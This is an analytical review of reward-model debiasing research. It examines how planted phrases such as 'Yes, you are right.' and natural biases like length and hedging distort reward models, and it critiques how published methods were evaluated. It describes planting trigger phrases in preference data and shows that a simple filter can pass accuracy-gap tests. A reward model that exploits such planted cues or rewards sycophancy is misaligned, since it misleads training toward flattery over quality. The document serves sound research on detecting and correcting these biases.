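An accuracy gap measures bias only if both tests use the same pairs. Li and colleagues describe making two versions of one evaluation set, which would meet this condition, but their overall accuracies suggest the evaluation was done differently. If every pair appeared once in each version, overall accuracy would be the average of the clean and adversarial accuracies. For the ordinary model at γ = 20 percent and α = 30 percent, that would be 88.3 percent. The published figure is 86.6 percent, which matches an average that weights the clean result at 80 percent and the adversarial result at 20 percent.

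The same rule, with γ as the weight of the adversarial result, reproduces 22 of the 27 overall accuracies to within a quarter of a point. The simplest explanation is that Li and colleagues added the phrase to a share γ of the evaluation pairs and left the rest clean. In that case, the two accuracies come from different sets of pairs, and the gap between them also reflects any difference in difficulty between the sets. Li and colleagues may instead have measured both accuracies on the same pairs and weighted the results afterwards, which would leave the gaps valid.

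If each gap compares accuracy on two different sets of pairs, with 2,000 evaluation pairs in total, for example, its standard error would be about 1.9 points at γ = 20 or 80 percent. Most of the gaps below 3 points could then be chance. The ordinary model's −6.7 would still be clear evidence of bias, and DIR's +4.1 would be just over two standard errors from zero. Each figure seems to come from a single training run. At γ = 80 percent and α = 30 percent, the ordinary model's clean accuracy was 82.3 percent, about four points lower than at the other two placement rates, which accounts for roughly half of its +8.4 gap in that setting.

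Comparing models within a row is less sensitive to this problem, since all three presumably faced the same pairs. At α = 50 percent, DIR's gap was higher than the ordinary model's by 3.5, 1.5 and 5.1 points as γ rose, so differences in the pairs' difficulty are unlikely to explain DIR's apparent penalty on the phrase.

The other comparison is between placement rates. If the evaluation pairs depend only on γ, subtracting the gap at α = 70 percent from the gap at α = 30 percent cancels any difference in difficulty. The result measures how closely a model's treatment of the phrase follows the training data. As γ rose, it was 7.6, 4.7 and 15.1 points for the ordinary model, 6.2, 5.3 and 5.2 for DIR, and 1.7, 1.3 and 4.8 for InfoRM. DIR therefore followed the planted association about as much as the ordinary model did at the two lower contamination rates and much less at the highest. InfoRM followed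 it least at every rate, which suggests that it came closer than DIR to ignoring the phrase, although DIR had the higher adversarial accuracy.

### A phrase placed at random in the test

Yang and colleagues planted a stronger bias to test CausalRM, which divides a model's representation into a causal and a non-causal part. They used the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" and Anthropic's dialogue data, which contain human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to begin 80 percent of its replies with the phrase. They then built the reward models on this model and trained them on pairs in which 80 percent of chosen and 20 percent of rejected responses contained the phrase. The reward models therefore started from a network that already used the phrase heavily, as often happens with natural biases.

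The test data had the phrase in each response with probability 30 percent, whether chosen or rejected. With independent draws, the test pairs divide as follows:

| Where the phrase appears | Share of test pairs | Effect of a bonus for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected response only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% | can turn a right choice into a wrong one |
| Chosen response only | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | can turn a wrong choice into a right one |
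| Both | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | none |
| Neither | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | none |

The effects on the first two groups partly cancel out in overall accuracy. Suppose a bonus lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points when only the rejected response has the phrase and raises it by 12 points when only the chosen one does. Overall accuracy falls by 0.21 × (20 − 12), or about 1.7 points. The same model would have a gap of −20 in the adversarial test that Li and colleagues describe.

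The results below are average accuracies in percent. The middle columns are for reward models trained with the phrase and tested with it, first on held-out Anthropic data and then on four other datasets. The last column is for models trained and tested on the original Anthropic data.

| Method | Told about the phrase | Anthropic data, planted | Other datasets, planted | Anthropic data, original |
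|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 59.2 | 53.9 | 70.6 |
| GoalRM | no | 62.2 | 56.9 | 71.1 |
| InfoRM | no | 66.8 | 57.3 | 70.8 |
| ODIN | yes | 66.7 | 57.5 | not reported |
| MMD penalty | yes | 67.1 | 57.9 | not reported |
| CausalRM | no | 70.6 | 61.2 | 72.3 |

(GoalRM is an earlier method that trains a reward model's representation by contrasting preferred and dispreferred responses.)

CausalRM had the highest accuracy. Among the methods with a figure for the original data, its accuracy also fell the least, by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary model and 4.0 for InfoRM. CausalRM led InfoRM by 3.8 points with the phrase and 1.5 without it, so a good part of its lead comes from being more accurate in general.

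CausalRM may still be influenced by the phrase, since its loss of 1.7 points is the same as in the example above, where the model had a considerable bias. It may also be much less biased than that model, but the published figures cannot distinguish the two cases. An adversarial test of the same trained models, with the phrase only in rejected responses, would distinguish them.

### More damage than the phrase can explain

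The ordinary model's accuracy, 59.2 percent, is too low for the phrase alone to explain. Suppose a model that gets 70.6 percent of clean pairs right gave the phrase an enormous bonus. It would get every pair right in which only the chosen response has the phrase, which is 21 percent of pairs, and every pair wrong in which only the rejected response has it. It would be as accurate as before on the remaining 58 percent, so its overall accuracy would be 0.58 × 70.6 + 21, or about 62 percent. A smaller bonus would normally do less harm, unless the model's wrong choices were more confident than its right ones.

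The difference is clearer on SHP, one of the four other datasets. The ordinary model was right on 54.2 percent of the original pairs there, so even an enormous bonus should have lowered its accuracy by only 1.8 points. Its accuracy instead fell 7.7 points to 46.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

Planting the phrase must therefore have made the reward model worse at judging content. A likely reason, also suggested earlier for planted styles in mathematics answers, is that once a model has learned the bonus, it learns little about quality from pairs in which the phrase already predicts the label. Such pairs make up 64 percent of the training data here. The extra fine-tuning on the phrase may also have damaged the starting model.

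This is a harm of biased data, and a method that avoids it is useful, but it is different from a preference for the phrase. Yang and colleagues' comparison combines the two effects in one number because it changes both the training data and the test data. Also scoring the models trained on planted data on the original test pairs would separate them.

### Why knowing the phrase did not help more

ODIN and the MMD penalty were given the exact feature to remove, yet they did no better than InfoRM. The three methods scored within 0.4 points of one another on the Anthropic data. Yang and colleagues don't report run-to-run variation for this test, but in their main experiment the averages on these data varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, so the order of the three is weak evidence of which works best.

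If these two methods had removed the bonus without otherwise harming the model, they should have stayed near the 70 percent that the other methods reached on the original data. Their settings may partly explain why they did not. Yang and colleagues ran every baseline with its official configuration, and ODIN's was developed for length, which every response has, rather than for a phrase that only some responses contain.

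The version of the MMD penalty may matter even more. In the experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, the conditional version did far better than the unconditional one, which penalises even an ideal model when the phrase appears mostly in chosen responses. Yang and colleagues don't say which version they used for their single MMD baseline, so CausalRM may have beaten only the weaker, unconditional one.

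InfoRM's results in the two experiments are reasonably consistent. It was the least affected by the phrase in Li and colleagues' data, where the association was weak, and lost 4.0 points in Yang and colleagues' data, where keeping the phrase improved the predictions much more. No experiment has tested both DIR and CausalRM, and these results can't be used to rank them because the planting rates and tests differed.

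### Is a fixed phrase sycophancy?

Sycophancy depends on what the user believes. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the response is "Canberra". A sycophantic reward model gives this response a higher score if the user suggested Canberra than if the user suggested Sydney. A reward model with a bonus for "Yes, you are right." adds the same amount in both cases, because the bonus depends only on the words of the response. Changing the user's opinion while keeping the response fixed would distinguish sycophancy from a phrase bonus, but none of the four experiments includes such a test.

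Li and colleagues inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." into answers to all kinds of requests, many of which presumably contained no opinion to agree with. The phrase is a strange way to begin an answer to a coding request, and a careful reader might mark the answer down slightly for it. The ideal gap may then be a little above zero, but this does not explain why DIR's gap was so much higher than the ordinary model's.

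The phrase "Sure, here is the response:" expresses willingness to help rather than agreement with the user. It is also not quite neutral in the harmlessness data, where the better response is often a refusal. The phrase contradicts a refusal that follows it, while before a harmful answer it signals that the model is complying. It could therefore be reasonable for a reward model to treat the phrase differently before refusals and before harmful answers.

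The data of Wang, Zhao and colleagues do contain opinions, but the user is always right. The chosen response therefore agrees with the user in every pair and the rejected one disagrees, whether or not the phrase is present. A reward model could get all the labels right by favouring whichever answer the user suggested. So the data contain a second association, between real agreement and the label, which is stronger than the one the researchers planted. The MMD penalty acts only on the phrase, so it does not stop a reward model from learning this second association. The evaluation would not detect the problem, because it counts occurrences of the phrase.

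Ng and colleagues corrected this in a later version of the experiment. The user suggests the correct answer in some prompts and an incorrect one in others, while the chosen response is always correct. They added "Yes, you are right." to 80 percent of chosen responses when the user was right and to 20 percent of rejected responses when the user was wrong, so the phrase appears only in responses that agree with the user. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, agreement by itself no longer predicts the label, but the phrase does. The phrase is in the chosen response alone in 40 percent of pairs and in the rejected response alone in 10 percent, so the best-fitting bonus is ln 4.

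In the test, they moved the phrase gradually from the chosen to the rejected responses and recorded each method's lowest accuracy. Their method, CARD, learns a representation that is independent of the phrase and trains the reward model on it. CARD's lowest accuracy was 63 percent, compared with 54 percent for the MMD penalty, 47 percent for an ordinary reward model and 49 percent for random scores. At the hardest setting, a model that followed the phrase whenever it appeared and otherwise guessed would get 30 percent, so the ordinary model relied only partly on the phrase.

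These reward models were small networks on top of BERT, a language model from 2018, and had little ability to identify the right answers. CARD stayed within 5 points of a model trained without the phrase, so where CARD did worst, even that model was right at most 68 percent of the time. The test also measures only the effect of a fixed string. Ng and colleagues had prompts with both right and wrong suggestions, so they could have scored the same response under each and measured how much the user's opinion changed the reward.

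*One Bias After Another* comes closer to this by comparing a response that repeats the user's suggested answer with one that gives a different answer. It separately measures how often a wrong suggestion changes a reward model's choice from correct to incorrect and how often a right suggestion corrects a wrong choice. A penalty on "Yes, you are right." could leave both rates unchanged, since neither response contains the phrase.

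## How a method can pass by fitting one planted feature

A few lines of code can pass the accuracy-gap test perfectly. Suppose a program deletes the phrase "Yes, you are right." from every response before the reward model scores it. The adversarial test adds this phrase to the rejected response, but the program removes it, so the reward model scores the same text as in the clean test. The gap is therefore zero, whatever the reward model has learned.

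This filter would have beaten the published methods on their own measure. Across the nine settings that Li and colleagues tested, the average absolute gap was 3.0 points for DIR and 1.7 for InfoRM. The filter would also do well on Yang and colleagues' test. If it cleans the training data too, an ordinary reward model simply trains on the original text, where it was as accurate as CausalRM, their best method, was on the data with the phrase. (Their planted reward models started from a network fine-tuned to use the phrase, which might cost the filtered model a little.)

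The filter has no effect on a preference for length, bold type or lists. It doesn't remove a preference for agreement either, since it doesn't catch "You're right about that." A gap of zero shows only that one string no longer changes the score. It doesn't show how the method closed the gap, and whether the method would work on another bias depends on that.

The filter is still a useful baseline. A method that needs a bias label for the phrase has the same information as the filter, so it should be able to do something the filter can't. The filter also shows why a gap should be reported alongside clean accuracy. If the filter deletes the phrase only at scoring time, the gap is zero even though the reward model trained on biased pairs and may have learned little about quality from them.

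### Labels made by the planting rule

ODIN, the MMD penalty and DIR all require labels showing which responses have the feature. In a planted test, the experimenter can copy these labels from the program that inserted the phrase, so every label is correct. A natural bias has no such record, so someone has to write a detector, which will miss some forms of the feature.

Missing some forms of a bias can weaken the correction and also leave the labelled form rewarded. Suppose agreement comes in two wordings, A and B, each in 40 percent of chosen and 10 percent of rejected responses, and never both in one response. The bias label marks only A, and the reward model has learned a bonus of 2.77 for B. Among chosen responses without A, two thirds contain B, so their average bonus is 1.85. A method that equalises the average scores of chosen responses with and without A will push the bonus for A towards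 1.85. Among rejected responses, the same calculation gives 0.31. Training would probably settle on a bonus for A between these two values, so both wordings would still be rewarded. An experiment that plants only wording A cannot reveal this problem.

Natural language inference researchers encountered the same issue several years earlier. In this task, a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, planted a token at the start of the second sentence that matched the correct label 80 percent of the time. They trained a small model on the token alone and combined it with the main model during training, much as the later product of experts for length bias does. They also tried weighting the examples, and a "learned mixture" in which the main model learns how much weight to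 give the small one on each example.

They then tested the methods on HANS, a dataset that targets a natural bias, models' tendency to assume that one sentence follows from another if the two share the same words. Here the small model had to rely on five hand-made measures of word overlap, which describe this bias much more roughly than the planted token described the planted one. The table shows the gain in accuracy over ordinary training, in percentage points. The first three columns use the same kind of recurrent network.

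| Method | Planted token | Planted token, reliability varies | HANS | HANS, with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example weighting | 6.1 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Product of experts | 6.9 | 8.6 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Learned mixture | 6.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Learned mixture with entropy penalty | 7.4 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The plain learned mixture matched or beat the product of experts on the planted tokens but had the smallest gain on HANS with both networks. Example weighting was the weakest on both planted tokens but the best on HANS with BERT. The BERT results varied a lot between runs, so the exact order there is uncertain, but the planted test would still have been a poor guide to choosing a method.

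The second column is for a version in which a marker at the end of the sentence showed whether the token was reliable. When the marker showed that the token was random, the product of experts gave the class the token pointed to a probability of 22.5 percent, where an unbiased model would give 33 percent. The main model had learned to subtract the small model's expected output. DIR may have overcorrected in a similar way at a placement rate of 50 percent.

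Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, made better use of a planted token by using it to help design their method and then evaluating the method on natural biases. They added the token to 30 percent of the training examples for BERT, a standard language model of the time. Early in training, accuracy rose to 100 percent on test examples where the token matched the label and fell almost to zero where it didn't. This suggested a way to find biased examples without a description of the bias, by training a copy of the model on a small sample, such as 2,000 examples, and treating whatever it gets right with high confidence as probably biased.

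On HANS, this approach did about as well as methods with hand-made measures of word overlap. On four other inference datasets, a method aimed at word overlap gained 1.2 and 1.4 points on two and lost 0.5 and 0.6 on the others. The same method with automatically found examples gained between 0.4 and 3.0 points on all four. The losses are small, even averaged over five runs, but a test on HANS alone would not have shown them.

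Methods of this kind can pass a planted test too easily because they assume that a model learns a bias sooner than it learns the task, and a single token that matches the label is about the easiest pattern to learn. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), a planted token matched the label 90 percent of the time, and a weak model relied on it so heavily that its accuracy fell to zero on the evaluation data. Such a model might miss a bias that takes longer to learn. The bias expert that Shen and colleagues used against length bias depends on the same assumption.

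### One wording, and settings chosen to suit it

"Yes, you are right." is a short sentence that begins with "Yes", addresses the user and expresses agreement. If training and test both use this exact string, a penalty on any of these properties closes the gap. A reward model that learned to mark down every answer starting with "Yes" would pass the test, but it would also mark down correct answers such as "Yes, 17 is prime."

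Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that such details can have large effects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often a language model gives in when a user objects to its answer. SycEval had found that models gave in more often when the objection came before the answer than when it came after. But in the two mildest of its four versions, only the early objection named an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues wrote a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 points. Once both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

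An even smaller change had opposite effects on two models. Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the question, and slightly rewording it, made one model give in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. This audit tested language models under pressure from a user, and nobody has run it on reward models. Still, if changing a template can change which model looks more sycophantic, a ranking of debiasing methods based on one phrase needs to be checked with other phrases.

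Tuning can also fit a method to the test. Clark and colleagues had no separate data with a similar shift, so they chose the weight of their entropy penalty on the test set, and they clearly reported this. The chosen weights ranged from 0.005 on planted tokens to 2.0 on a reading test with distracting sentences. On one version of that reading test, the learned mixture scored 42.3 without the penalty, slightly below ordinary training, and 51.8 with it. The whole gain over ordinary training therefore depended on a penalty weight they could not have chosen without the test data.

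Li and colleagues seem to have avoided this problem. They chose DIR's debiasing weight, λ = 1, in their length experiment and kept it for the planted phrase. Even for the planted phrase, though, the best value depended on the benchmark. On RewardBench, accuracy was highest at λ = 1 and fell sharply at 10. On RM-Bench, another set of response pairs with known better answers, λ = 10 was slightly better overall (70.2 against 69.4 percent). It raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 47.9 to 64.4 percent and lowered it on the easy ones from 88.9 to 74.9. A developer who cared mostly about hard pairs would therefore have picked a different λ from one who relied on RewardBench.

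### A second bias without a label

Real preference data contain many biases at once, and a test with one planted feature usually measures only that one. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) studied what happens to the others by building an image dataset for digit recognition with seven planted features, including background colour, texture and distracting shapes. Each feature matched the digit in 70 percent of training images. Methods given labels for one feature mostly relied on it less, but still relied heavily on the other six.

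Three of these methods improved accuracy by 7 to 8 points on a dataset of celebrity faces, where the only planned difficulty was a link between hair colour and gender. With seven biases, the same methods scored between 27 and 39 percent, while ordinary training reached 42 percent. They stayed below ordinary training even when they had labels for all seven features. The best result, 57 percent, came from a method that uses no bias labels.

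Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that reducing a model's reliance on one feature increased its reliance on others. This happened both on car images with a planted background and a planted object, and on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), concludes more generally that tests on known biases mainly confirm that a model avoids those biases, and that removing them can lead it to exploit unknown ones. *MiMu* (2025), a method for reducing several biases at once in transformers, leaves open how biases interact.

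*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a partial answer using a simplified linear model, in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount and the prediction is right if the total is positive. Removing one feature leaves the others as strong as before, but accuracy can fall on some groups of examples where the removed feature happened to help.

Suppose a reward model scores the content of the chosen response 0.4 points higher than that of the rejected one. Length bias adds 0.5 to the chosen response, which is longer, and a planted phrase adds 0.7 to the rejected one. The chosen response scores 0.2 higher overall, so the model ranks the pair correctly. After a method removes the length bias, the chosen response scores 0.3 lower, and the model ranks the pair incorrectly. Its adversarial accuracy has fallen, although the phrase still adds 0.7. An experimenter who looks only at accuracy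 could easily conclude that the model now relies on the phrase more.

Alavi found the predicted pattern in neural networks. One experiment used bird photographs in which the background and a watermark were both linked to the label. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on images where only the watermark was misleading. But accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, and it reached 98.2 percent when training covered both features. Another experiment had eight planted features, and training covered four of them. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

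With eight features, simple tests also had trouble finding the biases. Changing one feature rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found none of the features in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the model's score found all eight. This is another reason to report the size of a planted phrase's bonus alongside the accuracy gap.

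Only Li and colleagues have tested a reward model debiasing method on a planted phrase and a second bias together. They gave DIR one classifier for the phrase and another for length, each with a weight of 1, and trained on HelpSteer3 with the phrase favouring the chosen response (α = 70 percent). The table gives accuracy in percent and the gap in points.

| γ | Model | Clean | Adversarial | Gap |
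|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Ordinary | 84.4 | 82.6 | −1.8 |
| 40% | DIR, phrase only | 87.4 | 88.6 | +1.2 |
| 40% | DIR, phrase and length | 86.4 | 84.4 | −2.0 |
| 80% | Ordinary | 86.4 | 79.7 | −6.7 |
| 80% | DIR, phrase only | 87.2 | 86.2 | −1.0 |
| 80% | DIR, phrase and length | 86.6 | 85.1 | −1.5 |

Adding length debiasing at γ = 40 percent lowered adversarial accuracy from 88.6 to 84.4 percent. Li and colleagues call this a controlled trade-off, since 84.4 is still above the ordinary model's 82.6. But the joint model also scored 2.0 points higher than the ordinary model on the clean test, so the gap between its clean and adversarial accuracy was no smaller. At this setting, the joint model seems to be better at judging content and about as easy to mislead with the phrase. The benefit is much clearer at γ = 80 percent, where the gap shrank from −6.7 to −1.5.

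The lost support that Alavi describes could explain part of the drop at γ = 40 percent, if length had been helping the model pick the right response in some pairs. The two penalties may also have interfered with each other, or the drop may be partly chance, since each figure seems to come from one training run. Measuring the score difference between matched responses with and without the phrase would help tell these explanations apart.

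The joint model did best on RM-Bench. At γ = 40 percent, it was right on 70.0 percent of pairs, compared with 68.4 for DIR with length debiasing alone and 67.3 for the ordinary model. At γ = 80 percent, the figures were 68.9, 68.5 and 65.8. The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.48 to 0.44 in the joint model at γ = 40 percent, so most of the association with length remained, though some of it may be justified.

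Both biases in this experiment had labels. Li and colleagues also trained length-only models on data that contained the planted phrase but had no label for it, and the published results include only those models' RM-Bench scores. Running them on the adversarial pairs would have been a harder test, because it would have shown what happens to a planted bias when the method removes a different one.

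### When users want the feature

A planted phrase is never useful, so removing every trace of it does no harm. But many natural biases are exaggerated forms of a reasonable preference. For example, a user who asks for a full explanation usually wants a longer answer than one who asks for a date.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, studied this for length. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to open questions, and split the test pairs by whether people preferred the longer or shorter answer. "Balanced data" means removing pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. ALBM is their method. All figures except the correlations are percentages.

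| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when the longer answer won | Errors when the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.51 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | −0.11 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | −0.02 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

ODIN would pass a test of length bias because its reward has a near-zero correlation with length. But it made more errors where people had preferred the longer answer, and its overall accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

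ALBM keeps ODIN's quality score q and length score l, and adds a third head that reads only the prompt:

reward = q(x, y) + w(x) · l(x, y)

The weight w(x) can be large for a prompt that calls for detail and near zero for one that needs a short answer. ODIN in effect sets w to zero for every prompt.

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which the longer answer won "length-sensitive", but they sorted the pairs by which answer won, not by anything in the prompt. Always choosing the longer answer would give almost no errors in that group and only errors in the other, so part of the difference between the columns comes from the sorting itself. A better answer may also happen to be longer. Overall accuracy is stronger evidence. In five comparisons across datasets and base models, ALBM was more accurate than ODIN every time but more accurate than ordinary training only twice.

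Bu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, using questions on four topics, including cooking and legal advice. They lengthened one answer in each pair and shortened the other, then measured how much this changed the reward model's accuracy. ALBM's dependence on length varied between topics in roughly the way that human ratings did, while ODIN depended less on length. This shows that a method can treat prompts differently, an ability that isn't measured by a test where the planted phrase is always useless. It doesn't show whether the human raters were right to care about length.

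### A harder planted test

An experimenter can keep the advantages of a planted bias while making the test much harder to pass by accident. Each condition in the table targets one way a method can fit a single feature.

| Condition | How to build it | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen paraphrases | Write 40 agreeing openings, plant 20 in training and test with the other 20 | The method removed certain strings and left the preference for agreement |
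| A feature carried by meaning | Change the opinion in the user's prompt and leave both responses alone | The method works only on features that a text search can find |
| Even and reversed placement | Train at α = 50 and 20 percent as well as 80 | The method lowers the score of the phrase whatever the data teach |
| Noisy or absent bias labels | Flip 20 percent of the labels, then withhold all of them | The method depends on the experimenter's own record |
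| A second bias without a label | Plant a closing sentence independently, at the same rates | The method leaves the other bias in place or strengthens it |
| Prompts where the feature is wanted | Ask for the opening explicitly | The method suppresses the feature everywhere |

The phrase-deleting filter would pass at every placement rate if it had the full list of planted strings, but it would fail wherever the strings are new or wanted. Reporting its results next to each method's would show how much of the test a simple text search can pass.

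For the condition based on meaning, the experimenter could use factual questions and write the user's opinion so that it matches the chosen response in 80 percent of the contaminated pairs and the rejected response in the other 20 percent. The best-fitting bonus for agreement is then ln 4, or about 1.39, and no response contains an inserted phrase. To measure the bias, the experimenter scores the same response twice, once after a correct suggestion and once after a wrong one, as in the Canberra example. Short answers work best, since a longer reply to a mistaken user ought to mention the mistake.

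A method should get credit for passing a condition only if an ordinary reward model fails it. If an ordinary model trained on 20 openings gives no bonus to the other 20, the method has no bias to remove on those. Shrestha and colleagues found that their image networks barely used the planted position of the digit with any of the debiasing methods. After they added layers that gave the network access to coordinates, the accuracy difference due to position rose from 2–9 points to 11–26 points. Without this change, every method would have seemed to handle position well.

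Placing the planted feature evenly is the simplest check for overcorrection, and Li et al. included both this check and a reversed setting. Ye et al. and Ng et al. reversed the association only at test time, which would not reveal a model that penalises the feature.

Tests should include two kinds of label noise. Flipping labels at random simulates a detector that makes random errors, while labelling only half of the openings simulates one that detects some wordings and misses others. The second kind is probably closer to practice, and in the earlier calculation it left both wordings with a bonus. Methods such as InfoRM and CausalRM use no bias labels, so label noise should not change their results, which ought to give them an advantage here.

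For the second bias, the experimenter needs four versions of each test pair, in which the rejected response has neither feature, only the opening, only the closing sentence, or both. A fifth version puts the opening in the rejected response and the closing sentence in the chosen one. Accuracy on this version can fall when a method removes only the bonus for the closing sentence, for the reason Alavi gives. Average score differences would show whether the bonus for the opening has actually grown.

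When a prompt asks for a particular opening, the two responses can differ only in whether they have it. The filter removes that difference, which leaves no basis for choosing between them. A good reward model should prefer the response that follows the instruction and ignore the opening on other prompts. The training data should include a few hundred such pairs with correct labels, so that every method has a chance to learn the exception.

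The experimenter should choose all settings using a different planted feature, such as bold type, and then run the test once. Clark and colleagues similarly suggested a development set with a related but not identical shift, though they had none available. These conditions all use fixed responses, so the outputs of a policy trained against the reward model need a separate check.

The full test would take a moderate amount of compute. Three placement rates, three label conditions and three random seeds make 27 training runs per method, and the opinion-based version needs its own data and another 27 runs. One DIR run in Li and colleagues' length experiment took 67 minutes on eight GPUs. At that speed, all 54 runs would take about 60 hours per method on the same hardware.

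## Measurements on biases nobody planted

Planted biases are useful for testing only if the methods that remove them also remove natural ones. Yang and colleagues made the closest comparison within a single study, testing several methods on both length bias and their planted phrase. They trained reward models on mathematics data, grouped the chosen test responses by length, and took the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards. This is zero if the average reward is the same in every group.

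CausalRM scored 0.03, the MMD penalty 0.09 and ODIN 0.12. The three methods finished in the same order on the planted phrase, but two unrelated tests would rank three methods identically one time in six. The MMD penalty also led ODIN on the phrase by only 0.4 points, close to the variation between runs. CausalRM's first place in both tests is better supported, and Yang and colleagues designed that method themselves.

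ODIN's last place is surprising because its designers built it to remove length bias. The baseline reward models in this test gave longer solutions lower rewards, but ODIN's length head can absorb only a preference for longer responses, which may explain the result.

The measure has a weakness because it compares responses to different problems. Training on pairs doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. Hard problems tend to need long solutions, so if a model scores every answer to a hard problem one point lower, right or wrong, its average reward falls as length increases, even if it ignores length when comparing two answers to the same problem. The measure also depends on the scale of the rewards. Yang and colleagues describe rescaling the lengths but not the rewards, and halving all of a model's scores would halve its measured sensitivity without changing which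 answer it prefers.

### Sources other than the labels

In most planted-bias experiments, the labels are the only source of the bias. A natural bias can have other sources, and a method that only weakens the link between a feature and the labels would not address them.

The preference for longer responses that Li and colleagues found may be an example, since the chosen texts in their training data were on average 84 tokens shorter than the rejected ones. DIR removed most of the accuracy gap in their strongest planted-phrase setting, but it lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.533 to 0.468. Squaring these correlations shows that length accounted for 28 percent of the variation in reward before DIR and 22 percent after.

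The labels could still be the source, despite the average lengths. Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs both responses are short and the chosen one is 100 tokens longer, while in the other 40 both are long and the chosen one is 360 tokens shorter. The chosen responses are 84 tokens shorter on average, but the longer response wins 60 percent of the time. A reward model could fit these labels with a bonus that rises with length among short answers and then levels off, which is roughly the shape Zhao and colleagues found. According to *A Long Way to Go*, the longer response wins in 56 to 63 percent of pairs across several open preference datasets. Counting how often the longer response wins in Li and colleagues' data would show whether their labels favour length.

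There is better evidence that the underlying language model matters. *One Bias After Another* covers two reward models with 8 billion parameters that share a training pipeline but start from different language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The Llama version followed a user's wrong suggestion on 31 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer, and the Qwen version on 24 percent. But making the correct answer wordier lowered the Qwen version's accuracy more, by 13.9 points compared with 7.5 for the Llama version.

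Text classifiers behave similarly. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns that might predict the labels in a natural language inference dataset, then edited each pattern out of some examples to see whether a classifier's predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa, a related model with different pretraining, relied on six, although both were fine-tuned on the same examples.

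Zhang and colleagues also provide evidence that the starting model supplies part of a natural bias, but their evidence is weaker, because only one of the two reward models they trained without formatted pairs still preferred bold type. If the starting model does contribute, Yang and colleagues ran the most realistic planted test so far, because they taught the phrase to the starting model as well as tying it to the labels.

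### Corrections inside finished reward models

*One Bias After Another* measured natural biases in five finished reward models and tried to remove each one by subtracting a direction from the model's internal vectors. The length test used school mathematics questions with checkable answers, and paired an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise or verbose. A model without length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gap between the two cases in points.

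| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 | −5.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favours length so strongly that it scores well when the correct answer is verbose but no better than chance when it is concise. After the correction, it scores at chance in both cases. The four newer models penalise length. The correction closed about three quarters of the gap in three of them and about a quarter in Skywork-Llama-8B. Part of the remaining penalty may be justified, because a language model wrote the verbose versions and could have introduced mistakes.

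Reward models also penalise answers that admit doubt. When a correct answer began by admitting to not being entirely sure, accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average across the five models. After the correction, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The researchers built the correction from the same opening they tested, so this result resembles a planted-phrase test. They therefore also examined 257 cases from RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, in which the correction had changed a model's choice. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred responses at 3.3 on a ten-point scale, against 2.4 for the previous choices. The correction seems to affect more than one phrase, though the difference is modest.

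The correction also introduces errors. When a model ranks the plain answers correctly, it should also prefer the plain correct answer to the hedged one. The four newer models did so in 85 to 100 percent of such cases before the correction, depending on the dataset, but in only 56 to 77 percent afterwards.

The correction reduced position bias much more in DeBERTa than in the newer models. When the researchers moved the correct option between positions A and D in mathematics questions, DeBERTa's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, and the correction cut this to 4.3. The largest improvement among the newer models on these questions was from 10.8 to 7.9.

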